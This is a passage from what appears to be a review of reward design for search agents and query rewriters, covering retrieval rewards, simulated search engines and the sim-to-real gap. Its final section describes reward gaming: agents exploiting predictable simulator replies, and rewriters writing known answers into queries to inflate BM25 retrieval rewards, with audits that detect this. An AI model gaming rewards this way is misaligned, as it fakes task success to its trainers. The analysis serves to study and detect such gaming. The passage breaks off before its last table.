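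*Generalized Pseudo-Relevance Feedback* (Tu, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses two retrievers to reward its query rewriter. The rewriter reads the top results of a first search and writes a new query. For each question, the GRPO stage randomly picks either BM25 or E5 to score the queries, using nDCG@10 plus a weighted share of recall@100. Wording that helps only with BM25 gains nothing when E5 is picked, so training favours wording that helps with both. Before that stage, the rewriter learns from 30,000 examples, chosen from 200,000 for the largest improvements with both retrievers.

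Tu and colleagues report better results than earlier methods across several retrievers and collections. Mixed rewards are also practical for black-box search because a developer can run BM25 and E5 locally and use the black-box engine only for the final test. However, a rewriter trained this way cannot learn anything that neither BM25 nor E5 rewards, such as the use of PubMed's Boolean operators.

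## Experiments on final answers: do retrieval rewards help?

Most people who ask a question want an answer, not a ranked list, so a higher retrieval score helps them only if the answers improve too. Some experiments test this by training a search agent with a retrieval reward as well as an outcome reward. Others train a query rewriter separately and give the documents it finds to a fixed answering model.

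### A bonus for wrong answers

Jin and colleagues, whose agents performed well after a change of search engine, also tested whether a retrieval reward would improve the agents' answers. They trained the agents on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, with E5 as the retriever. The reward depended on the correctness of the answer, the format of the output and, for wrong answers only, whether the reference answer appeared anywhere in the retrieved text.

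| Final answer | Required layout | Answer string retrieved | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | yes | yes or no | 1 |
| correct | no | yes or no | 1 − f |
| wrong | yes | yes | f + r |
| wrong | yes | no | f |
| wrong | no | yes or no | 0 |

The format reward f was 0.2 for the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.4 for the 7-billion-parameter model, and the retrieval bonus r was 0.1. The bonus was meant to reward useful queries even when the final answer was wrong. For example, the smaller model received 0.3 instead of 0.2 if it retrieved the answer but got the question wrong. The next table shows the average percentage of correct answers over seven sets of questions.

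| Model and training method | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 38.9 | 34.0 |
| 3B, GRPO | 38.2 | 38.5 |
| 7B, PPO | 43.4 | 41.9 |
| 7B, GRPO | 42.0 | 41.0 |

Only the first row shows a large change, with accuracy falling on all seven sets. One unstable run could have caused that drop, since the researchers stopped any run whose reward collapsed and tested the last version before the collapse. The other differences are at most 1.5 points. The table shows no sign of a benefit and only weak evidence of harm.

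Jin and colleagues offer two explanations. The outcome reward may already teach good queries, because finding the right passage makes a correct answer more likely. The string check may also push the agent away from search habits it would otherwise have learned.

They also tried bonuses of 0.3 and 0.5, and accuracy fell as the bonus grew. They take this as a sign that retrieval rewards are unnecessary, but the reward formula suggests another reason for the drop. For the 7B model with a bonus of 0.5, a wrong answer after a successful search earns 0.9, so a right answer adds only 0.1. Even with a bonus of 0.3, the same wrong answer earns 0.7, while a correct answer in the wrong layout earns 0.6. At these sizes, the experiment mostly tests the effect of rewarding wrong answers nearly as much as right ones.

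*LexiHorizon* (2026) uses the opposite condition and gives a bonus for extra searching only if the answer earns some credit. This avoids rewarding wrong answers, but it provides no guidance on questions that every attempt gets wrong, where Jin and colleagues' bonus could have helped most.

An agent may also reach a correct answer without help from the search. *Search-G1* (2026) therefore estimates whether the agent could have answered from memory and whether its answer relied on the retrieved evidence, and adjusts the credit accordingly. In the main tests, the resulting agents had competitive accuracy and made fewer searches than other search agents.

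### The same string check in a separate stage

The string check can reward irrelevant passages, but this can't be the whole explanation, because *Beyond Outcome Reward* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used the same check and found a benefit. Its method, DeSA, splits training into two stages. In the first, an attempt earns 1 if the answer string appears in any retrieved text and 0 otherwise, whatever the agent answers. In the second, an attempt earns a reward only if the final answer exactly matches the reference.

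With a 3B model, average accuracy was 33.6% for the outcome reward alone, 35.0% for an equal mixture of the two rewards and 36.3% for the two-stage training. With a 7B model, the two-stage training raised average accuracy from 39.6% to 41.8%. Much of the small model's gain came from Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions and where the two-stage training raised accuracy by 11.5 points. On the other six sets, the average gain was 0.4 points for the mixture and 1.3 for the two-stage training.

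DeSA also had more faults to correct. In 23% of attempts, the 3B agent trained only on outcomes either didn't search, repeated a query or sent an invalid one, and DeSA cut this to 7%. Jin and colleagues' format reward already discouraged invalid queries. With that reward and no retrieval reward, their GRPO agents reached 38.2% and 42.0% on the same seven sets, slightly better than DeSA at both sizes.

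Those agents started from base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, whereas DeSA started from instruction-tuned ones. The difference matters because a format reward lowered the accuracy of Jin and colleagues' instruction-tuned GRPO agents at these two sizes. A retrieval reward can therefore improve one training recipe without making it better than another recipe that has no such reward.

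Retrieval and answer accuracy also diverged in DeSA's first stage. The share of correct answers peaked after about 50 steps and then dropped abruptly, while the share of attempts that retrieved the answer string kept rising. The searches may have remained as useful to a reader, because the same model both searched and answered, and nothing in the first-stage reward preserved its ability to answer. Wang and colleagues switch to the second stage just before the drop, and found that switching later slowed recovery and made training less stable.

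### Which search gets the credit

In October 2026, Huang and colleagues compared ways of judging the retrieved text and ways of assigning credit, using the same 4-billion-parameter model throughout. They judged the text with three signals: the answer-string check, evidence coverage, and the stricter form of coverage that accounts for dependencies between facts. Unlike Jin and colleagues' bonus, these signals also applied when the answer was correct.

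A search earns credit only for progress beyond the best level reached so far in the attempt:

credit for search t = max(0, progress after search t − highest earlier progress)

A search earns no reward for finding the same passage again. If coverage goes from 0 to 0.5, stays there and then reaches 1, the three searches earn rewards of 0.5, 0 and 0.5.

The simpler way to use these credits is to add a quarter of their sum to the answer's F1 score, so the whole attempt shares them, including its useless searches. The alternative, local credit, leaves the outcome reward unchanged. It compares each search with those made at the same step in other attempts at the same question, and changes the advantage only for the words of that query.

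Suppose the agent makes five attempts at a question and gets all five wrong. Outcome-only GRPO learns nothing because the rewards are equal. But if the first search found half of the evidence in one attempt and none in the other four, the credits are 0.5, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.1 and their standard deviation is 0.22, so the successful query's standardized credit is about +1.8 and the others get about −0.45. The method halves these values, adjusts them for query length and adds them to the advantages of the query words, so the model can learn from the search even though every answer was wrong.

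The table gives the average F1 score, multiplied by 100, over 3,197 questions from seven sets. With the outcome reward alone, the score was 51.25.

| Signal | Added to the whole attempt | Credited to the search |
|---|---|---|
| Answer string | 52.66 | 53.51 |
| Evidence coverage | 52.64 | 54.34 |
| Coverage with dependencies | 52.82 | 52.96 |

Each average has a standard error of up to about 0.9 points, and the researchers used these seven sets while developing the method, so the smaller gains are uncertain. Still, the left-hand column suggests that a better relevance check helps little if the credit is spread over the whole attempt. Coverage needs annotated passages for every subquestion, yet in that column it did no better than string matching. It did better only when the credit went to the search that had found the evidence.

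Huang and colleagues then shuffled the credits among searches made at the same step for the same question. The total credit stayed the same, but it often went to the wrong search. The score fell to 52.22 with evidence coverage and to 50.39 with answer strings. The second score was lower than the score from training with no retrieval signal. So the benefit depended largely on giving credit to the right search.

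Another test weakens Jin and colleagues' argument that the outcome reward is enough. With coverage credit applied only to questions where the attempts' answer scores differed, the agent scored 54.02, close to the full method's 54.34. With the credit applied only to ties, where all the attempts had the same answer score, it scored 52.07. If the outcome reward were enough, local credit should help only with ties. The searches therefore contained information that was missing from the answer scores, even when those scores varied.

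Local coverage credit raised F1 by 4.8 points on questions that need several facts and by 1.2 points on single-fact questions. This is consistent with the outcome reward being least informative about individual searches when there are several of them. On a separate set of 1,200 questions, average evidence coverage rose from 27.5% to 32.0%, with almost no change in the number of searches. At a given level of coverage, however, the answers were not consistently better, so there is little sign that the agent learned to use the evidence better.

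### Better queries for a fixed answering model

When a separate, fixed model writes the answers, training the rewriter can't damage the ability to answer. Yuan and colleagues tested their Contriever rewriter this way on HotpotQA, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answering from the top 5 or top 20 documents.

| Query | nDCG@10 × 100 | Accuracy with 5 documents (%) | Accuracy with 20 documents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
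| No search | – | 25.3 | 25.3 |
| Original question | 41.0 | 36.5 | 41.4 |
| Rewritten by prompted Gemini-2.5-Flash | 39.2 | 38.1 | 42.3 |
| Rewritten by the trained rewriter | 52.4 | 43.7 | 46.9 |

The trained rewriter improved accuracy by 7.2 points with 5 documents and 5.5 with 20. The gain is naturally smaller with 20 documents, because the answering model receives a passage at rank 15 whether or not a better query moves it to the top. Ma and colleagues' earlier rewriter for Bing had a weaker effect on answers.

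Gemini's queries scored 1.8 nDCG points lower than the original question but led to slightly higher accuracy at both depths, which contradicts Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that higher nDCG consistently leads to better answers. Gemini's queries may have found useful passages that nobody had labelled. A gain of 11 nDCG points went with better answers in this experiment, but a difference of one or two points is weak evidence about answer quality.

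Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *s3*, criticize metrics such as nDCG and recall as disconnected from answer quality. Their own results support retrieval rewards more than this criticism suggests. They used BM25 to retrieve documents and Claude 3 Haiku to answer, and compared the original questions with queries from a DeepRetrieval model trained on Natural Questions. The rewritten queries raised average accuracy from 44.1% to 52.3%, with gains on all six question sets. DeepRetrieval's reward for factual questions is also based on answer strings, so a crude check can train a rewriter to produce useful queries when that is its only task.

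Their s3 system replaces the retrieval score with the benefit to a fixed answering model:

reward = accuracy with s3's documents − accuracy with the original question's top three documents

They trained s3 only on questions where those three documents had led to a wrong answer, so the second term is always 0 and the reward depends only on whether the fixed model now answers correctly. With Claude 3 Haiku answering, s3 reached 58.9%, compared with 51.1% for plain retrieval with the same E5 retriever. s3 also beat DeepRetrieval, but s3 used a larger model, a different retriever and several searches, so the reward may not be the reason. With documents found by Search-R1, an agent rewarded for its own correct answers, Claude 3 Haiku reached 57.8%. An outcome reward can evidently teach good searching too, though Search-R1 used 170,000 training examples and s3 used 2,400.

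*QAgent* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a drawback of training one model to both search and answer. In its analysis of Search-R1's training, searching and answering improved together at first, but later the agent earned more reward mainly by making better use of what it had retrieved. That later improvement doesn't help someone who wants to connect the agent to a different answering model. QAgent's second training stage therefore rewards correct answers from a fixed model and adds 0.5 if the answer appears anywhere in the agent's attempt.

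When each agent wrote its own answers, QAgent and Search-R1 scored almost the same, 29.4% and 28.9%. When a separate 7B model answered from the documents they retrieved, QAgent scored 31.9% and Search-R1 28.2%. QAgent also plans its searches and can send several queries at once, so the second stage may account for only part of the difference.

### Entity rewards for a separate refiner

*QREF* adds a separate rewriter to search agents that have already finished training. Its refiner, an 8-billion-parameter model, reads the agent's reasoning and rewrites each batch of queries before they reach the web. The reward depends on the entities, such as people or clubs, listed for each search:

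1. The training program runs both the agent's queries and the refined queries on a real web search engine.
2. A batch finds an entity if at least 3 of the top 10 results for one of its queries mention it.
3. Each entity scores +1 if only the refined queries find it, +0.1 if both batches do, −0.8 if only the agent's queries do and −0.2 if neither does.
4. The reward is the average over the entities. It is −1 instead if the refiner produces no usable queries, or if the average is negative and at least half of the refined queries return nothing.

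Suppose a search needs four entities, A to D. The agent's queries find A and B, and the refined queries find B and C. The reward is (1 + 0.1 − 0.8 − 0.2) / 4 = 0.025. Sending the agent's queries unchanged would have earned (0.1 + 0.1 − 0.2 − 0.2) / 4 = −0.05. Both sets of queries find two entities, so the weights slightly favour changing the queries even when the total number found doesn't improve.

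QREF's main results combine its query rewriter with an evidence filter, another model that removes irrelevant search results before the agent reads them. The table separates the effects of the two, showing the percentage of correct answers by the agent WebSailor on BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. BrowseComp is a set of hard questions that need long web searches.

| System | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH |
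|---|---|---|
| WebSailor alone | 10.8 | 19.0 |
| With the refiner | 12.9 | 22.8 |
| With the filter | 13.5 | 15.2 |
| With both | 17.6 | 25.3 |

The refiner alone therefore added 2.1 and 3.8 points, much less than the combined gains of 6.8 and 6.2. BrowseComp-ZH has 289 questions, so the 3.8-point gain there means 11 more correct answers.

Even these gains don't all come from the retrieval reward, because the small refiner first learned to imitate rewrites by GPT-5.2. With the filter in place, reinforcement learning improved on imitation alone by 1.2 to 3.4 points in seven of eight comparisons and scored 0.4 points lower in the eighth. When prompted to act as the refiner, GPT-5.2 scored higher than the trained refiner in seven of the eight, although it sent many more queries.

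### Why the results differ

The experiments compare retrieval rewards with very different alternatives, which accounts for some of their disagreement.

| Study | Relevance check | Credit goes to | Answering model | Compared with | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | answer string | whole attempt, if the answer is wrong | the agent itself | outcome and format rewards | −4.9 to +0.3 |
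| Wang and colleagues | answer string | whole attempt, in a separate stage | the agent itself | outcome reward | +2.2 and +2.7 |
| Huang and colleagues | answer string or evidence | whole attempt or one search | the agent itself | outcome reward | +1.4 to +3.1 (F1) |
| *QREF* | list of entities | one batch of queries | a separate agent | imitation | −0.4 to +3.4 |
| Yuan and colleagues | labelled documents | one query | a separate model | original question | +5.5 and +7.2 |

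The largest gains come from comparing a trained rewriter with no rewriter. These gains show that training on retrieval can improve answers, but not that a retrieval reward adds much once a system has learned from its answers. Gains over systems that had already learned to search were at most about 3 points.

Credit assignment is the design difference with the best evidence, because Huang and colleagues varied it while keeping the model, questions and retriever fixed. Their results also suggest that the relevance check matters mainly when credit goes to the right search. The evidence for training the rewriter separately is less direct. Separate training protects the answering model from the decline that DeSA's first stage produced, but none of these studies trained the same rewriter with the same retrieval reward both with and without a separate answering model.

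## Simulated search environments and their transfer to real search

Reinforcement learning requires a huge number of search queries, and commercial engines charge for each one. Many researchers therefore train with a simulated search environment, which may be a language model that writes search results or ordinary search software running on an artificial collection of documents. The trained model then has to work with a real engine, which may differ from the simulated one more than BM25 differs from a dense retriever.

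Most of these experiments train search agents and reward them mainly for the final answer. They can show whether an agent still finds answers after moving to a real engine, but they reveal less about how it phrases individual queries.

### Cost, noise and control

*SearchGym* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) calculates that one training pass over 30,000 questions, with 8 attempts per question and 3 searches per attempt, takes 720,000 searches and costs over $500 in fees. *ZEROSEARCH* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar cost for a much smaller run. Its 200 training steps, each with 64 questions and 5 attempts per question, come to 64,000 searches at one search per attempt. The paper puts the cost at $586.70 for Google searches through a paid service, and at $70.80 for the processors that run its largest simulator.

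The first estimate implies a price of about 0.07 cents per search, and the second about 0.9 cents. At the lower price, 64,000 Google searches would cost about $45, less than the simulator, so a simulator isn't always cheaper for a short run. The savings are clearer in long runs. In *LiteResearcher*, Qu, Li and colleagues (2026) made 73.2 million calls to local search and page-reading tools in one training run, which would have cost about $51,000 at 0.07 cents each.

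Live results also change over time. In *ProMMSearchAgent*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to answer questions about images, and they argue that these changes make experiments almost impossible to repeat. *REDSearcher* (2026) lists unstable interfaces as another obstacle. With a simulator, the trainer can control the quality of the results, check that a search can find the answer to every question, or withhold information that a real engine might show immediately.

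### How ZeroSearch imitates Google

ZeroSearch, Sun and colleagues' system, trains a search agent with a language model in place of the engine. It works in four steps:

1. A language model answers questions using a real search engine, and the researchers collect its queries and the documents that come back.
2. A language model judges whether each document contains enough information to answer its query, and labels it useful or noisy.
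3. The researchers fine-tune a Qwen2.5 model with 3, 7 or 14 billion parameters to write both kinds of document. The prompt casts the model as Google and asks for five useful or five noisy documents of about 30 words each. It also contains the user's question and the correct answer, so that the simulator can write about facts it would not otherwise know.
4. During reinforcement learning, the agent sends its queries to this simulator. For each search, a random draw decides whether the prompt asks for useful or noisy documents.

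Real searches are therefore still necessary for the first step, though not for the reinforcement learning itself. The chance of noisy documents rises as training goes on:

noise(i) = p₀ + (b^(i/m) − 1) / (b − 1) × (p₁ − p₀)

Here i is the current training step, m is the total number of steps, and p₀ and p₁ are the chances of noisy documents at the start and the end. The constant b is 4 by default and makes the increase slow at first. If the chance rises from 0 to 0.5 over the run, then halfway through, 4^0.5 is 2, so the fraction is 1/3 and the chance is about 0.17. After three quarters of the run, it reaches 0.30.

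The agent is meant to learn the output format and how to use the search tool before the results get worse. Too much noise early on could be harmful, since Jin and colleagues' agent stopped searching when its engine returned random passages.

Sun and colleagues compared the rising noise schedule with a constant noise level of 0.5. An agent based on Qwen2.5-3B scored 34.47 with the schedule and 32.59 with constant noise. But the schedule also used less noise overall, rising only from 0 to 0.25 for this model and averaging about 0.10 over the run. The agent may have benefited from the gradual increase or simply from better documents.

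The agent's reward is the F1 score of its final answer, because an exact-match reward had led to overlong answers. Each update covers only the words the agent wrote, not the simulated documents. When the researchers included the documents in the update for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, its average score fell from 36.1 to 34.5.

### Results on Google

In the test, every agent searched Google. The table shows the average percentage of exactly correct answers across seven question sets. All the agents started from Qwen2.5-3B, which scored 8.82 before reinforcement learning.

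| Size of simulator | Simulator with a prompt only | Fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 29.44 | 30.47 |
| 7 billion parameters | 31.39 | 33.53 |
| 14 billion parameters | 31.50 | 34.47 |

An agent trained on Google itself scored 32.81. The agent trained on the largest fine-tuned simulator scored slightly higher, even though Google was also the test engine, and the one trained on the smallest scored slightly lower. Fine-tuning the simulator helped at every size, which suggests that a prompt alone does not make a language model's documents similar enough to real results.

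A lead of 1.66 points is small. Six of the test sets seem to contain 500 questions each and the seventh fewer, which would give each average a standard error of roughly 0.9 points. However, Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison with six starting models, and the simulator scored higher every time, by 0.5 to 3.6 points. For training agents of this size, the simulator was therefore about as good as Google or better.

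### A simulator with the answer in its prompt

On a real engine, the wording of a query largely decides whether the right document comes back. In ZeroSearch, the instruction to write useful or noisy documents has a strong influence of its own. Let u(q) be the chance that query q brings back the answer. If the simulator followed the instruction perfectly and ignored the wording of the query, then

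u(q) = 1 − noise(i)

for every query. With noise at 0.25, a precise query and a clumsy one would both bring back the answer 75% of the time. Their average rewards would be about equal, and training would have no systematic tendency to favour the precise one.

The actual simulator lies somewhere between this extreme and a search engine. It also reads the query, and its training documents were labeled by whether they answered the query. A direct test would send it good and bad queries for the same question and count how often it returned the answer, but the published evidence is less direct.

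Sun and colleagues print examples in which the same query gets both useful and noisy documents. Only the useful ones include the correct answer, so the instruction to the simulator can decide the outcome even when the query doesn't change. For the question of who came second in the 2018 Tour de France, the useful documents correctly name Tom Dumoulin, an answer supplied in the prompt. But the simulator made up some of the surrounding facts, such as listing Geraint Thomas, who won the race, as third.

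Google probably copes well with clumsy queries, so the agents could have succeeded there by learning when to search and how to use the results, without learning much about phrasing. Zhang and colleagues tested a released ZeroSearch agent with 7 billion parameters on the E5 retriever with a copy of Wikipedia, which may handle clumsy queries less well. It answered 39.9% of questions correctly. Search-R1, which had trained on Wikipedia, reached 52.6% in its PPO version and 39.7% in its GRPO version. We can't attribute the PPO version's lead over ZeroSearch to the simulator, because its lead over the GRPO version was just as large.

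The simulator also lacks the biases of a particular retriever. It can return a document that says "villain" for a query that says "bad guy". This may protect the agent from the kind of failure that Cha and colleagues' rewriters had when the engine changed. But the agent also can't learn what works on the engine it will eventually use, and it may learn the simulator's quirks instead.

### The four parts of the sim-to-real gap

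Robotics researchers have long dealt with a similar problem, since a robot that walks in a simulator may fall over on a real floor. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, apply their framework to agents built on language models. They define the sim-to-real gap of a policy π as

G(π) = score in the simulator − score in the real environment

where both scores use the same measure. They trace the gap to four elements of reinforcement learning, which translate to search as follows:

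| Element | What has to match in a search simulator |
|---|---|
| Observation | the text that the agent reads in the results |
| Action | the things it can do, such as opening a page |
| Transition | the way in which the results depend on the query |
| Reward | what the training score counts, including costs |

Putting the answer in ZeroSearch's prompt creates a transition gap. Fine-tuning on real results narrows the observation gap.

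A negative G does not mean simulated training is as good as real training. An agent may score higher on Google than in its simulator because Google returns better documents, and an agent trained on Google might do better still. To judge a simulator as a training tool, researchers need to train one agent in it and another on a real engine, then give both the same test with real search, as Sun and colleagues did.

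### Transition: real search software in an invented world

SearchGym runs ordinary search software on invented documents. Zhang and colleagues generated a network of about 3,600 fictional people, cities, companies and other entities, linked by relations such as marriage or location. A language model wrote a Wikipedia-style page for each. The researchers then generated 15 search queries for each link from one entity to another, and kept the link only if at least 5 of the queries found the second entity's page. They turned chains of 1 to 12 links into more than 41,000 questions. Generating all the text cost $50.

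In this world a query has to match a document, so phrasing matters again. The agent can't answer from memory, because the facts exist nowhere else. Qwen3-8B answered 17.6% of simple held-out questions before training and 75.0% afterwards.

The filter on links guarantees that sound reasoning can lead to the answer, but it does so by removing links to pages that are hard to find. If only 4 of 15 sensible queries find a page, the filter removes the link, even though a query rewriter should learn to overcome this kind of vocabulary mismatch. The search software also tolerates spelling mistakes. An agent could therefore learn to plan long searches in SearchGym without much practice at rewording failed queries.

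Zhang and colleagues tested the agent on the live web with GAIA, a set of research tasks for AI assistants, and xbench-DeepSearch, a set of difficult search questions. They compared it with ASearcher, an earlier agent. All three agents in the table started from Qwen2.5-7B. A question counts as solved if any of four attempts is correct.

| Agent | GAIA (%) | xbench-DeepSearch (%) | Searches per question | Pages opened per question |
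|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASearcher, trained with local documents | 26.2 | 43.0 | 7.0 | 0.03 |
| ASearcher, trained on the live web | 38.8 | 32.0 | 5.9 | 0.07 |
| SearchGym | 42.7 | 49.0 | 3.7 | 0.90 |

The SearchGym agent scored highest on both GAIA and xbench-DeepSearch and searched least. Its lead over the web-trained agent on GAIA was four questions out of the 103 tested. On xbench-DeepSearch, it led the web-trained agent by 17 points but the locally trained one by only 6.

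After training in the invented world, the agent also trained for 200 steps with the real Wikipedia to accustom it to real documents. Zhang and colleagues did not run an ablation without these steps, so the steps' contribution is unknown.

Zhang and colleagues report that a Llama agent trained in SearchGym beat both ZeroSearch and Search-R1 by about 80%, but the comparison is uneven. Their scores for ZeroSearch and Search-R1 are identical to those in Sun and colleagues' earlier paper on all seven question sets, so they appear to be taken from it. In that paper, the agents searched Google and their answers had to match exactly, whereas the SearchGym agent searched Wikipedia and a language model judged whether its answers had the right meaning.

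### Transition: stored copies of the web

Stored copies of real pages preserve more of how results depend on the query than simulated results do. Qu and colleagues stored about 32 million web pages and built their own search engine for them. They argue that ZeroSearch loses the fidelity of real pages because a language model writes its results. They also deleted the source page of each early training question, so the agent had to find the answer elsewhere. When tested with live search and page-reading services, their 4-billion-parameter agent answered 71.3% of GAIA's text questions correctly. This is good evidence that the skills transfer, but there is no matching agent trained on the live web to compare it with.

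Yan and colleagues also trained an image agent to search a local copy of Wikipedia, then tested it with Google. On FVQA-test, a set of questions about images, it scored 63.1%, compared with 58.0% for MMSearch-R1, an earlier agent trained to use online search tools. But Yan and colleagues also used a new reward and a newly built set of training questions, so the higher score can't be credited to the local copy.

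*REDSearcher* recommends that a stored collection include all the evidence for each question, with the intermediate facts, plus enough distracting material to make the search realistic. *MetaResearcher* (2026) objects that Qu and colleagues' collection never changes once built, so agents don't learn to handle information that changes over time or sources that conflict. The objection about change seems stronger than the one about conflict, since the collection's 32 million real pages, from more than a million sites, must contradict one another in many places.

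### Observation: results that the model writes for itself

*SSRL* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the model simulate the search engine itself instead of using a separate simulator. The model writes a query, then the results a search engine might return, and finally an answer, all in one continuous text. It earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer in the required format, 0.9 for a correct answer in the wrong format, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 otherwise. Without calls to another system, training was 5.53 times faster than with ZeroSearch.

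The method relies on knowledge that the model has but doesn't reliably use. Llama-3.1-8B answered 87.2% of Bamboogle questions correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts. Choosing the most frequent answer helped only slightly, so the difficulty is in picking out the right one. After training, the same model averaged 43.1% on six question sets without outside search, up from 25.0% with a step-by-step reasoning prompt.

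This training can't teach the model anything about a search engine, because its queries affect only the text it writes next. Fan and colleagues therefore replaced the self-written results with real ones from Google or a local collection. They also narrowed the observation gap by hand, editing the real results to remove patterns that were absent from the training data. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

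| Trained model | Own results only | Up to 1 real search | Up to 3 real searches | All searches real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35.2 | 40.0 | 41.9 | 41.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.1 | 41.6 | 35.5 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.0 | 29.8 | 32.8 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.2 | 38.0 | 47.9 | 46.8 |

Real search helped three of the models. For Qwen2.5-7B, G is 30.2 − 46.8, or −16.6 points, because the model's own knowledge was a poor substitute for a search engine. For Llama-3.1-8B, G is +2.9 points when all searches are real. Fan and colleagues suggest that this model handled real results poorly because they differ from the text it had generated for itself. It also had the least to gain from outside information because its own knowledge was the most extensive.

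Fan and colleagues tried a rule that used real search for the first query, and after that only when the model's uncertainty rose while it was writing a query. The rule raised the larger Llama's score from 40.2% to 41.7% and cut its average number of searches from 2.6 to 1.5, but it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by 3.4 points.

Real search also lowered scores on BrowseComp, the set of hard web questions, from 3.9% to 1.4% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 6.2% to 4.1% for Llama-3.2-3B. The scores without search may be inflated, because both models were trained on the test questions themselves, using their own most common answer to each question in place of the correct one. Fan and colleagues noticed that the small models tended to name a candidate first and then check whether it met the requirements. This approach may work better for answering from memory than for search, where the documents should suggest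 the candidates.

The observation gap can also arise because simulated text is too clean. *DeepStress* (2026) tests how agents react to unreliable sources using generated documents, which it acknowledges may be cleaner and less varied than real results. Its simulator returns one document per search, so an agent never has to compare conflicting documents from the same results page.

### Action: learning when to open a page

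A real search agent usually sees short snippets and decides which pages to open. SearchGym includes this choice. When Zhang and colleagues removed it and returned full documents automatically, the average score fell from 52.1 to 47.0.

Alibaba's Qwen team found that a simulator can change this habit in a direction that a live engine does not. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (June 2026) describes a language model trained to predict how seven kinds of digital environment, including search tools, respond to an agent. For search training, the team built 1,000 fictional worlds, each based on a database with 300 to 500 rows. One world includes a 2029 smartphone ranking with real brands and invented models. The database supplies the correct answers, and the simulator writes search results and web pages to match.

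The test was WideSearch, 200 tasks in which an agent fills in tables with information from the web. The team trained the same 35-billion-parameter model in the simulator and with a live search engine. The table below covers the first 60 training steps. It shows the F1 score for individual cells in the agent's tables, and the average number of calls per task at the start and end of this period.

| Training environment | F1 × 100 | Searches | Pages opened |
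|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 50.3 | 5 → 3.5 | 2.5 → 4.0 |
| Live search engine | 45.6 | 5 → 3.5 | 2.5 → 1.5 |

Both agents learned to search less often, but the one trained in the simulator learned to open more pages, while the one trained on the live engine learned to skip them. The simulator was instructed to write snippets that "tease information without fully answering", so its agent needed the full pages. Snippets from the live engine often contained enough information on their own. Opening more pages probably helps to fill a large table, but for a simple factual question it may only add time and cost.

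The 4.7-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of the simulator. A live engine can't find facts about a fictional world, so the two agents must have trained on different questions. Unlike the live engine, the simulator was also designed to return unhelpful snippets. The result therefore supports the combination of invented questions and controlled snippets, at least early in training.

In another experiment, *Qwen-AgentWorld* trained a model only to predict how environments respond, not to act as an agent. Its WideSearch score rose from 33.4 to 46.2, about the level the other model reached with live search training. Some of the improvement on this test may therefore come from a better general understanding of tools rather than practice at searching.

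The team's simulator partly fixes the transition gap in ZeroSearch. It also has the correct answer during training, but it is instructed to return only information relevant to the current query. In some of the reasoning the team examined, the simulator identified a query as unrelated to the answer and left the answer out of the results, which penalizes irrelevant queries. A relevant but badly worded query may still get better results than it would from BM25, because a language model can often infer what the user meant even when no words match.

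Search was also the hardest environment to imitate. A language model compared simulated responses with real ones and scored them from 0 to 100 for format, accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. The best scores were 37.8 for search, 68.5 for software engineering and 70.1 for calls to other tools. Simulated search still produced a useful agent. Close imitation may matter less for an agent learning a general routine than for a rewriter learning which queries work best on one engine.

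### Reward: correct labels and free searches

Training in a simulator can provide a more accurate reward than training on real data. Zhang and colleagues had a language model check the questions used to train Search-R1, and it flagged 20.6% as faulty. The most common fault, at 12.75%, was an answer that could change over time. For example, the answer to a question about the rank of India's economy is listed as "seventh", but the researchers give "fourth" as correct, so an agent that finds the current figure gets no reward. SearchGym derives its answers and documents from the same network, so the two should agree.

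Simulated rewards can also leave out factors that matter in real search. Liu and colleagues warn that agents trained only for accuracy may ignore delays and fees. In a simulator, a search doesn't lower the agent's reward unless the designer adds a penalty.

Yan and colleagues addressed a different problem, that a local collection may not contain the answer. Before training, their model tried each question eight times without tools, and they marked the question as needing a search if every attempt failed. The agent then earned 0.2 out of a possible 1 for correctly choosing whether to search or answer directly, even if the search found nothing. This helps it learn when to search, but a badly worded query earns the same 0.2 as a good one.

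A policy may also raise its score by exploiting patterns in a simulator's responses. *LOGIGEN* (2026) found this with a simulated user, a language model that gives an agent instructions and replies to its questions. When the simulated user's replies were highly predictable, the agent earned higher training rewards but became worse at the actual tasks. More varied replies reduced the problem.

The Qwen team argue that their tests in real environments rule out such exploitation as the source of their gains. The tests do show that the agents learned something useful outside the simulator. But an agent can learn useful habits and simulator-specific tricks in the same run, and a good overall score would not reveal the tricks. For search, researchers could check for these tricks by sending queries from late in training to a real engine and seeing whether they retrieve the answer as often as they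 did in the simulator.

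## Tests for reward gaming: answers in queries and other shortcuts

A policy's average score doesn't show how the policy achieved it. One way to find out is to change a single part of the output, keep the rest and score it again. Jiang and colleagues did this with DeepRetrieval's queries, and *HERALD* (2026) is about counterfactual audits of "proof-of-retrieval" rewards. Most of the other evidence is less direct and comes from researchers who noticed odd behaviour during training, changed the reward and watched what happened. Some reward formulas also have loopholes that would allow gaming, though no trained policy is known to have used them.

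### Taking the answer out of the query

For factual questions, DeepRetrieval's reward depends on the rank of the first passage that contains an accepted answer. The reward is 5 if that passage is in the top 5, 4 if it is in the top 20, and falls in steps to −3.5 if no such passage is in the first 3,000. The retriever was BM25, which ranks passages by the query words they contain, so a rewriter that can already produce the answer can raise its reward by writing it into the query. BM25 then ranks passages containing those words higher, even if they are about something else.

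Jiang and colleagues tested how much this knowledge injection contributed:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each rewritten query and looked for text that matched an accepted answer and that the rewriter could not have taken from the user's question.
2. It then wrote a copy of the query without that text.
3. BM25 ran both versions, and the researchers compared the scores.

The table shows how often the first passage contained an answer, how many of DeepRetrieval's queries contained an injected answer, and what happened when the researchers removed those answers.

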